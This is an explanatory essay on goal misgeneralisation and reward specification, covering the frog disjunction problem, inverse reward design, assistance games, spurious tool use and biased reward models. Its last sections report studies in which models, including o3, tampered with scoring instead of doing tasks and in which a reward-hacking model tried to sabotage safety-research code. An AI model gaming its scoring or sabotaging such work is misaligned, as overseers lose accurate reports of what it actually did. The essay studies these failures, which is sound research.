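Philosophers have long discussed the same problem using the example of a frog. A frog snaps at small, dark, moving things, and where frogs live, most of these are flies or other insects. It will also snap at a dark pellet that an experimenter moves past it. Some state in the frog's brain triggers the snap, and philosophers disagree on whether that state is about flies, about food, or about small, dark, moving things.

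A theory of what a state is about has to allow for the state being wrong. The simple causal theory, which holds that a state is about whatever causes it, doesn't allow for this. Both flies and pellets cause the frog's state, so on this theory the state is about "a fly or a pellet", and a frog that swallows a pellet has made no mistake. Jerry Fodor named this the disjunction problem. The same problem arises for the robot if its goal is defined as whatever it goes to, because then it can never go to the wrong thing.

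### The appeal to history

One group of answers appeals to history. Frogs snap because snapping fed their ancestors, so a frog that snaps at a pellet, which provides no food, has made a mistake. In the corridor case, this approach implies that the robot's goal is the coin, as does the historical reading of Wright's analysis.

But a designer who rewards the coin and one who rewards the wall can end up with identical robots, as the underdetermination argument showed. If a robot's goal depends on its training history, these two robots have different goals. They would still behave the same way in every corridor anyone could build, so the difference in their goals would explain nothing about their behaviour.

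History also fits more than one candidate goal. Flies were food, and they were also small, dark and moving, and frogs survived because flies had all of these properties together. Philosophers who accept the historical approach have disagreed about which description to use. Ruth Millikan argued for food, and Karen Neander for small, dark, moving things. The corridor raises the same problem, because each success involved a coin, the contact that the software detected and the number 1 that the learning rule received.

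De Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, gives a reason not to treat the reward number as the agent's goal. He asks what the reward function of reinforcement learning corresponds to in natural agents such as humans. If reward is the innate signal that food or pain sets off, then science and love are only ways to get more of the signal, and the best life would be spent pressing a button that produces it. If reward is instead achieving goals that people acquire, the theory has to explain how they acquire them, and learning a new goal seems to require a target already in place.

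De Font-Reaulx proposes that a reward signal is evidence about "basic value", a hidden quantity that the mind tries to increase. The mind uses the signal to update its estimate of basic value, much as the brain uses light on the retina to update its estimate of how far away an object is. That estimate is about distance, not about the retina. On this view, an artificially produced signal is misleading evidence, like an optical illusion, and a rational agent would have no reason to seek it.

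De Font-Reaulx's account explains how a goal could be about something beyond the reward signal, but not whether that goal is the coin or the wall. Suppose an agent begins with a probability of 0.3 that coins have basic value and 0.7 that walls do. Both hypotheses predict every reward in the training corridor, so after a million episodes the probabilities are still 0.3 and 0.7. The account also requires an agent that represents basic value. REINFORCE has no variable for it, and the corridor robot can succeed without one.

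### The appeal to use

Another approach is to examine how the system uses its internal states. If a pattern in the robot's network tracks the wall, and the robot's steps depend on that pattern, then by this standard the robot's goal is the wall, even if the designer rewarded something else. Researchers could test this by altering the pattern and checking whether the robot changes direction. The goal can differ between parts of one agent, as it did for the actor and the critic in CoinRun.

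For many networks, it would be unclear what goal, if any, the agent has. In the earlier two-weight policy, the wall's weight was three times the coin's, so both influenced every step. Calling the goal "three-quarters wall" would describe how much each feature influences the robot, not what outcome the robot is after.

The original question also applies to the pattern itself, because a pattern that responds to the wall may respond to any tall vertical edge, and the wall was the only one in the training corridor. The agents that found yellow lines through the image's green channel are a real example, since the feature they detected had no everyday name.

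### Behaviour in new cases

The remaining approach identifies the system's goal by what it would do when the candidate goals lead to different actions. Suppose the designer places the robot in an open room, equally far from two things. The table shows what a robot with each goal would choose.

| Choice | Goal: coin | Goal: wall | Goal: coin at a wall | Goal: coin or wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin alone, or bare wall | Coin | Wall | No preference | No preference |
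| Coin at a wall, or coin alone | No preference | Coin at a wall | Coin at a wall | No preference |
| Coin at a wall, or bare wall | Coin at a wall | No preference | Coin at a wall | No preference |

Each of the four goals produces a different column, so three kinds of choice are enough to tell them apart. Training never required the robot to choose consistently in these cases, but it may do so anyway. Brown and Young's agents had mostly consistent preferences between objects that had never given them any reward.

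The disjunction problem is most serious for this approach. Suppose the robot also goes to plastic coins. It might want anything round and yellow, or it might want real coins and be unable to tell the difference. To find out which, an experimenter would have to improve the robot's eyesight or teach it about plastic, then see whether it still went to the plastic coins. Both would require changing the frozen policy, and the result may then describe a different robot.

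This last approach is still the most useful for a designer who wants to know what a robot will do after training, because it is the only one that defines the goal by future behaviour. Defining the goal by the robot's history is better for judging whether the robot has failed. Neither approach guarantees that a frozen policy has a single goal that tests could find.

### One goal in several forms

*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) applies the linguistic distinction between syntax, or form, and meaning to reward functions. "Rex chased the cat" and "the cat was chased by Rex" differ in syntax but have the same meaning. Abel and Ho treat a reward function as a form that gets its meaning from how it ranks policies. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and two reward functions that give the same ranking express the same goal.

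By this standard, the reward functions for the coin and the wall mean the same thing in the training corridor, because they rank all policies identically there. Their meanings differ once the environment includes corridors with the coin elsewhere, because the rankings then differ. The question of whether the robot learned "coin" or "wall" therefore has no answer until someone specifies which environments to include.

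The distinction also limits what researchers can conclude from looking inside a network. Abel and Ho give the example of two people, one who wants to eat out less and one who wants to cook at home more. They represent their goals differently and plan differently, but would act roughly the same way. If researchers found that the robot's network represented the wall but not the coin, they would know the form of its goal, but the goal's meaning would still depend on the range of corridors.

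Abel and Ho also hold that goals combine in a way that behaviour does not. Suppose one rat wants a big cheese and a small blue one to one side of the direct path, while another wants the same big cheese and a small pink one on the other side. Averaging their routes leads straight to the big cheese and misses both small ones. A rat that combined the goals would collect all three cheeses, but a robot that stores only its moves can combine only those moves.

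A ranking of policies is hard to find in a trained robot, though. The robot follows only one policy, and its behavior doesn't show how it would rank the others.

Some goals cannot be expressed as an ordinary reward function. Abel and Ho cite a 2021 theorem about goals that divide policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones. For some of these goals, no reward function that depends only on the current situation gives every acceptable policy a higher value than every unacceptable one.

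For example, a designer might want a robot to pass two pillars on the same side, but not mind which side. "Left, left" and "right, right" are acceptable, and the two mixed plans are not. A reward function of this kind assigns four numbers, one to each side of each pillar. The acceptable plans together use each number once, and so do the mixed plans. The two pairs have the same total, so the acceptable plans cannot both score higher than the mixed ones. The designer could solve this by including the robot's first choice in the description of its situation at the second pillar.

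An observer can attribute the wrong goal to a robot that behaves perfectly. If the robot passes both pillars on the left, the observer can easily find a reward function that makes this the best plan. But any such function that ranks "left, left" above both plans that mix left and right must also rank it above "right, right", which the designer considers just as good.

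## Agents that can represent the intended goal

An observer who watches a robot pass two pillars has to guess its goal from very little evidence, and a robot that tries to infer its designer's goal has the same problem. If it succeeds, it has the reference to the intended goal that the learners in the corridor and in CoinRun lacked. Some researchers build this inference into the agent by making it treat its reward function, or a person's behaviour, as evidence about the goal. Language models instead have text and instructions, which already contain a great deal of information about what people want.

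### The reward function as evidence

A robot that has its reward function as code can run the code in situations that never arose in training, but this helps only if the designer had those situations in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of Alice, an engineer whose robot must reach a target quickly and avoid grass where possible. Alice expects only grass and dirt, so her code doesn't penalize lava. A robot that follows the code literally may drive through lava.

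Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call the function Alice wrote the proxy reward and the function that captures what she wants the true reward. They assume that a designer is more likely to write a function if it produces behaviour that earns more true reward in the training environment. The robot can then reason backwards from the function Alice wrote to the functions she might have meant.

They calculate the reward for a path by counting its features, such as squares of grass, and multiplying each count by a weight. Let w̃ be the weights Alice wrote, w a candidate for the true weights, and φ̃ the average feature counts of a robot that follows w̃ in training. The probability of each candidate, given what she wrote, is:

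P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

P(w) is the prior, the robot's probability for w before it sees her code. Z(w) is the sum of exp(β w·φ̃′) over all the functions she could have written, each with its own counts φ̃′. The fraction is therefore the probability that a designer who wanted w would have written w̃. β sets how good the robot assumes she is at writing the function. If β is 0, the robot treats every function as equally likely, so it learns nothing about w from her code.

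### The lava example in numbers

Suppose the training map has two routes to the target. The direct route crosses three squares of grass, and the other stays on dirt but takes two more steps. Alice could write a function that sends the robot across the grass or one that sends it around, and she chooses the one that sends it around. For her, each extra step has a weight of −1. The robot initially assigns equal probability to her not minding grass (a weight of 0) and her disliking it (a weight of −2 per square). Let β be 1.

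- If she doesn't mind grass, the detour is worth −2 to her and the direct route 0. She would write the second function with probability e⁻² / (e⁻² + e⁰) = 0.12.
- If she dislikes grass, the detour is worth −2 and the direct route −6. The probability is e⁻² / (e⁻² + e⁻⁶) = 0.98.

The robot's probability that she dislikes grass rises from 0.5 to 0.98 / (0.98 + 0.12) = 0.89.

The robot learns nothing about lava from her code, because neither route contains any and the weight on lava is always multiplied by 0. If the robot began with equal probabilities for lava weights of −10, 0 and +10, it still has them afterwards, even though her code in effect sets the weight to 0. The underdetermination argument still applies, but the robot can now take it into account.

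A robot that is uncertain about the reward for lava may still drive through it. Suppose the direct route on a new map crosses one square of lava, and the way round is four steps longer. The average of the possible rewards for lava, −10, 0 and +10, is 0, so a robot that maximises expected reward values the direct route at 0 and the detour at −4, and drives through the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that planning for expected reward is the same as planning with the average reward function, which ignores how uncertain the robot is. Their robot instead chooses the route with the better worst case. The worst case is −10 through the lava and −4 round it, so the robot goes round. It would also avoid an unfamiliar square that held a pot of gold, which they list as a limitation.

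Comparing worst cases also requires a reference point. If the features happen to be coded so that one action has a count of 0 for every feature, that action is worth exactly 0 under every candidate. A cautious robot will then choose it unless an alternative is better under all of them. In preliminary tests, measuring each path against the average feature counts from training worked best.

### Results in Lavaland, and a cost

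Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in small grid maps. The training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and lava covered 5 per cent of the test maps. When the robot had a separate yes-or-no feature for each terrain, it reliably avoided the lava.

In a harder version, the robot had no lava feature, only 50 numbers describing each square. Alice fitted her reward to examples of target, dirt and grass, so that reward gave lava an arbitrary value. The robot avoided lava nearly as well as before when her reward used the raw numbers. It did worse when her reward used the output of a classifier that had to label every square as target, dirt or grass, because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target.

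Another test broke a correlation like the one between the coin and the wall. In training, two sensors gave matching readings for every square, but in the test, one sensor's reading for lava matched grass and the other's matched the target. A robot that followed the reward weights as written could head for the lava. The robot that inferred the true reward went to a target for which both sensors gave matching readings.

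In the corridor, the designer's code correctly rewards the coin, but code that rewarded the wall would have produced the same behaviour in training. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues hold that two such functions deserve equal credence, whichever one the designer wrote. A robot using the method that starts with equal priors therefore ends with a probability of 0.5 for each. If the coin is on the second square, a planner that simply ran the code would fetch it, while this robot would not know which way to go. The method guards against mistakes in the code by ignoring what the code implies about new situations, even when the code is right.

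The robot could resolve such doubts by asking the designer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected these follow-up questions to be essential, and *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) developed the idea by having the designer compare reward functions.

### Assistance games

An assistance game goes further and puts the person inside the problem. A person and an assistant act in the same environment and share one reward function, which depends on parameters θ that only the person knows at the start. The two together try to maximise:

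J = E[Σ γᵗ⁻¹ R(sₜ, aₜᴴ, aₜᴿ; θ)]

Here sₜ is the state at step t, and aₜᴴ and aₜᴿ are the actions of the human and the assistant (R for robot). The assistant's policy depends on everything it has seen so far, but not on θ. Its success depends on the person's actual goal, not their approval, so it gains nothing by only appearing to help.

An assistant in such a game has a reason to ask questions. Suppose it thinks a person is equally likely to want the coin or something by the wall. Delivering the right thing scores 1, delivering the wrong thing scores 0, and asking a question subtracts 0.1. Guessing scores 0.5 on average, while asking first scores 0.9. If the assistant is already 95 per cent sure, guessing scores 0.95 on average, so it should act without asking. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) applies this kind of reasoning to conversation.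 Users can set the penalties for reading a question, writing an answer and receiving the wrong action.

The person can also act in ways meant to make their goal clear. Someone who wants the coin and not the nearby wall might veer towards the coin earlier than necessary, and an assistant that expects this will treat the early veer as a sign that they want the coin. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) solves such games exactly when a single step can remove all the robot's uncertainty. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient learning methods for a repeated game in which the assistant responds after seeing an action that depends on the person's private information.

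### A game with 10⁴⁰⁰ goals

Earlier experiments on assistance games mostly used about ten possible goals or fewer. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, based on the building game Minecraft. A person builds a house from a plan in an 11 × 10 × 10 grid of blocks, helped by an assistant that cannot see the plan. The reward is 1 for each block that either of them correctly places or removes, and −1 for each mistake.

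PPO, the standard model-free method, failed at this, and its basic form produced an assistant that built none of the house. Laidlaw and colleagues think the reward was too noisy, since it also depended on what the person did and on luck in guessing the plan. Early in training, the clearest pattern was that placing blocks usually lost points, so the assistant learned to do almost nothing. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped slightly, but they warn that this could be dangerous because an assistant might then gain by keeping the person from working.

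AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from acting on it. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next. A search procedure then uses these predictions to compare possible actions.

Training the assistant required a simulated person. Programs trained only to build well predicted people's actions poorly, and programs that imitated people built too slowly. A combination of imitation and planning worked best. This simulated person took 245 actions alone and 179 with the assistant, which built about a quarter of the house. An assistant that imitated a human expert saved only about four actions.

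Real people rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for a human expert. Some were impressed that it learned from corrections. When a person removed one or two wrong blocks, it would remove the others of the same kind.

The network learns its predictions from training data, so they could also contain spurious correlations. If every training house with a stone base also had a flat roof, the network might predict a flat roof from the base. Laidlaw and colleagues tested the assistant on houses it had not trained on, but these came from the same collection. The simulator also supplied the true plan to the learning rule after the assistant had acted, whereas most human goals have no such plan to train on.

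### What the inference depends on

Inverse reward design and assistance games both need a good model of the person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that designers make independent errors, but note that real designers may be systematically biased. If Alice always forgets the same kind of hazard, a robot that expects random slips will misinterpret her code. An assistant that treats every removed block as a correction will misinterpret an accidental removal. For this reason, *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* tests its assistant on simulated users that differ from the assistant's model of them.

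The prior must also include the true goal. If a robot gives "real coins only" a probability of 0, no evidence can raise it, because Bayes' rule multiplies that 0 by the likelihood of the evidence. This could easily happen in an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. If the robot described terrain only by its colour values, probably no weighting of those values would express what Alice wants. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) argues that existing assistance games cannot represent the open-ended, changing preferences that people bring to language models, and extends the games to cover them.

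*The Specification Trap* (2025) objects more fundamentally that assistance games assume a person has a utility function, even though they let the assistant be unsure which one. Someone who cannot rank happiness against justice may not have a utility function, and the assistant would then keep refining its estimate of something that doesn't exist.

The agent must also be built to act on its conclusions about the goal. The robot in Lavaland avoids lava because its programmers wrote the worst-case comparison into its planner, and AssistanceZero's search procedure uses its guesses about the plan to choose actions. A policy trained by reward alone is not guaranteed to act on an estimate of the goal, even if its network contains an accurate one.

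### Stating a goal and acting on it

An agent represents a goal if something in it carries information about the goal, which it may show by stating the goal correctly. The goal governs the agent if its actions depend on that information. Suppose the corridor robot can read, and a sign in every training corridor reads "coin". When asked what its designer wants, the robot answers "the coin". But stepping right always earned the reward in training, so checking the sign before moving would not have earned it more. If the designer changes the sign to "gate" and the robot still walks right, the sign does not govern its steps.

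A language-model agent is in a similar position whenever reinforcement learning rewards something that merely accompanies following the instructions. It starts out understanding the instructions far better than the robot understands the sign, but training may not make it use that understanding in a particular decision. Experimenters can test whether the agent uses it by changing the task or an irrelevant detail and observing the agent's behavior.

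### Spurious Tool Use

Yang, Zhang and colleagues ran such a test on agents that can call tools in *Spurious Tool Use* (2026). They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open language model, to answer questions using web search and a Python interpreter. Of the 1,000 training questions, 500 were factual and benefited from searching, and 500 were mathematical and benefited from Python. The agent received a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise.

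In each training run, all the questions of one kind contained the same irrelevant cue. The cues for factual questions were a label resembling a web-index entry, a tag reading "REFERENCE", and an instruction to put the final answer between answer tags. The cues for maths questions suggested programming, such as the header of a notebook cell. After training, the agent received each test question with and without the cue.

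Agents that had seen a search-like cue on factual questions started searching the web when the same cue appeared on maths questions. The table shows how many percentage points the cue added to the search rate on two sets of maths problems. The last two columns are for agents that also received a penalty for unnecessary tool calls.

| Cue | DeepMath | GSM8K | DeepMath, with penalty | GSM8K, with penalty |
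|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web-index label | 19.9 | 39.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Answer tags | 21.7 | 9.5 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| "REFERENCE" tag | 7.7 | 20.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The problem often had little effect on accuracy. On GSM8K, the agent's search rate was 40.1 per cent with the web-index label and 0.9 per cent without it, but its accuracy was 83.0 per cent with the label and 84.4 per cent without. An agent can search, ignore the results and still answer correctly, so a developer who checked only the final answers would probably not notice the problem.

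The shortcut affected how the agent approached the maths problem, but the agent was still trying to solve it. Similarly, the agent in Pong may still have been trying to return the ball while it watched the wrong paddle. The experiment therefore shows that an instruction doesn't always determine an agent's intermediate decisions, but it doesn't show an agent with the wrong final goal.

### When the shortcut forms

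Cues that suggested programming had no comparable effect. Pairing them with maths questions in training led to few extra Python calls on factual questions, and agents trained without any cue showed similar increases. Yang and colleagues suggest that an agent learns to associate a cue with a tool only once it can use the tool well. The agent's accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45 to 75 per cent over the 30 training steps, while its accuracy on maths stayed between about 45 and 50 per cent.

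The meaning of a cue also matters. Adding the programming cues to factual questions, which the agent did learn to answer, raised the search rate by at most 3.5 points. A label that suggests the web is apparently easier to connect with searching than one that suggests code. Pretraining made the agent more vulnerable in this respect by teaching it which words go with which tools.

The evidence about competence is limited, however. The agent learned only one of the two tools well, but the tools also differed in many other ways. A training run in which the agent mastered Python would be a better test. Yang and colleagues also trained only one agent for each condition, so some of the differences between cues may be due to chance.

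The same caution applies to an apparent threshold. When only 80 per cent of the questions with answer tags were factual, the tags still added 11.7 points to the search rate on DeepMath, but at 70 per cent they added nothing.

### Why the penalty worked

The penalty relied on a second language model, GPT-5 Nano, to classify each tool call as necessary or unnecessary. A search counted as necessary only if a competent model could not answer the question without it. Each unnecessary call reduced the agent's reward by 0.5. Necessary calls earned no bonus, since a bonus might have encouraged the agent to make calls it didn't need.

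The training method generates eight responses to each question and strengthens those that score above the group's average. Suppose all eight are correct and four of them include a needless search. Without the penalty, every response scores 1, so none is above or below average and the update neither favours nor discourages searching. With the penalty, the four that searched get 0.5 and the average is 0.75, so the update favours the responses without a search.

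This cannot be the whole explanation, because the cue never appeared on a maths question during training in these runs, so the penalty never directly punished the behaviour it removed. The penalty may have taught the agent to consider the kind of question before searching, or it may just have made searching rare. Yang and colleagues report accuracy with the penalty only for maths questions, where it held up, so their results don't show whether the agent still searched when a factual question required it.

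### Training that reduced spurious reliance

An earlier result seems to show the opposite. Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation or Causation*, studied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether the final answer is right. To measure how far a model relied on superficial features, they added irrelevant numbers to 500 maths problems. For example, a question about a function f might also state that a = 7 and b = −5. They then calculated the fraction of its accuracy that the model lost, so a fall from 60 to 45 per cent would be a loss of a quarter.

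For Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a smaller model related to the one in *Spurious Tool Use*, this loss fell from 39 per cent before training to about 17 per cent after 2,000 steps. In another comparison, Fu and colleagues trained copies of a base model on the same problems, either with verifiable rewards or by imitation of a stronger model's written reasoning. Imitation gave better results on the ordinary problems but worse results on those with irrelevant numbers.

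They also tested whether the model's reasoning determined its answer. They replaced the written reasoning with random steps and, separately, added a misleading hint to the question. Ideally, the random steps change the answer and the hint does not. The 3B model met this standard on one of six tasks before training and on four afterwards. The number rose less steadily in a run that started from the base version, going from zero to one, back to zero and then to two. Across both runs, larger increases in this number went with larger falls in spurious reliance (correlation −0.68, p = 0.065, just short of the usual standard for significance).

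The two findings are compatible if training corrects only the mistakes that lower the reward. Using an irrelevant number in a calculation usually makes the answer wrong, so rewarding correct answers discourages it, but a model that searches the web unnecessarily usually still gets the answer right. Yang and colleagues also planted a perfect correlation in the training questions, while Fu and colleagues used ordinary maths problems. No experiment has yet varied these two factors separately.

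### Spurious features in reward models

No program can check whether a reply is kind or helpful, so developers often train a separate reward model on human judgements. People choose the better of two responses, and the model learns a score r for each. In the standard version, the probability that people prefer response A to response B is:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

A reward model can learn to score preferred responses higher by relying on any feature that tends to accompany them, such as length or a flattering tone. A language model trained on these scores then learns to produce the same features. The reward model has learned a spurious correlation, which makes the language model's reward misspecified.

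Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, planted a spurious feature in the training data by starting 80 per cent of the preferred responses and 20 per cent of the rejected ones with the same stock phrase of compliance. If the additions were independent, only the preferred response had the phrase in 64 per cent of pairs, and only the rejected one had it in 4 per cent. When just one response in a pair had the phrase, it was therefore the preferred response 94 per cent of the time.

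In the test data, the phrase was equally common in both. A standard reward model picked the preferred response in 59.2 per cent of pairs, 11.4 points fewer than the same type of model trained on clean data. The alternative, CausalRM, lost only 1.7 points. It splits its internal description of a response into two parts and calculates the reward from one of them. The other part is meant to hold irrelevant features, and training removes anything from it that would help predict people's preferences.

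CausalRM still learns what matters from the preferences. If the phrase had appeared in every preferred response and no rejected one, it would have been an excellent predictor, and the training objective would not have marked it as irrelevant. The method probably depends on exceptions, such as rejected responses that contain the phrase, just as a robot needs a few training examples with the coin away from the wall.

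Length can also bias reward models' scores in either direction. On maths problems, the standard models in this study gave longer solutions lower scores, although people often worry that reward models favour long replies.

The study also shows that a misleading reward model can make a language model worse. Training on scores from InfoRM, a rival model designed to filter out irrelevant information, lowered a language model's average accuracy on two sets of maths problems from 66.9 to 48.0 per cent, and the predicted reward diverged sharply from the actual results. Training on CausalRM's scores raised accuracy to 74.0 per cent.

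### Models that know the user would object

A language model can exploit a faulty score even though it can tell that the user does not want this. METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems, described such cases in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025). OpenAI's model o3 sometimes raised its score on programming and research tasks by interfering with the scoring instead of doing the work. It did so in about 30 per cent of attempts at one group of tasks, where it could usually see how the scoring worked, and in under 1 per cent of attempts at another group. When METR asked the model ten times whether such behaviour matched the user's intentions, it answered no every time.

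The model could therefore represent the intended goal, which rules out the simplest explanation, that it had misunderstood the task. Unlike the corridor robot, it could make the relevant distinction, but it still acted against the intended goal, as Ngo and colleagues had argued a capable model might.

The answers are weaker evidence about what happened during the attempt, because a model, once asked, can infer what the user would think without having considered it earlier. The task instructions also explicitly called for a high score, which conflicted with the unstated purpose. The result does not settle Turner's dispute with his critics about whether trained agents seek reward.

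### Changing what an exploit teaches

The instructions a model receives during training can affect what it learns from an exploit. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on real programming tasks whose scoring could be exploited. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in ways that training had not rewarded, including trying to sabotage code for safety research.

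The researchers then repeated the training with a prompt that described exploiting the scoring as acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting. The model still cheated in nearly all its attempts, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) describe a simpler case in *Inoculation Prompting*. They trained a model on Spanish replies written in capital letters. If the training prompt said that the model always speaks Spanish, the trained model answered in capitalized English when the prompt was absent. It had learned to write in capitals generally, but not to write in Spanish.

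The two-weight policy from the corridor suggests one reason. Suppose a model's tendency to exploit a score depends on a general weight and on a second weight that counts only when the prompt permits exploits. If the model exploits with probability 0.5 without permission, a rewarded exploit adds 0.1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.05 to the general weight. If permission already raises the probability to 0.99, the same exploit adds only 0.1 × (1 − 0.99) = 0.001. The permission keeps the general weight from growing much, similar to how a familiar cue blocks learning about a new one.

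MacDiarmid and colleagues favour an explanation based on meaning. In the text a model learns from, cheating tends to appear alongside other bad conduct, so learning to cheat may make the model more likely to behave badly in other ways. If the prompt permits the exploit, it no longer counts as cheating, and the association has less effect. This explanation fits their result better than blocking does, because the model kept exploiting the scoring at almost the same rate.

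Developers can inoculate a model only against behaviour they can describe in advance. The faulty scoring also continues to reward the exploit, so the model gets more practice at it. A user's prompt that resembles the permission given in training could then bring the exploit back.
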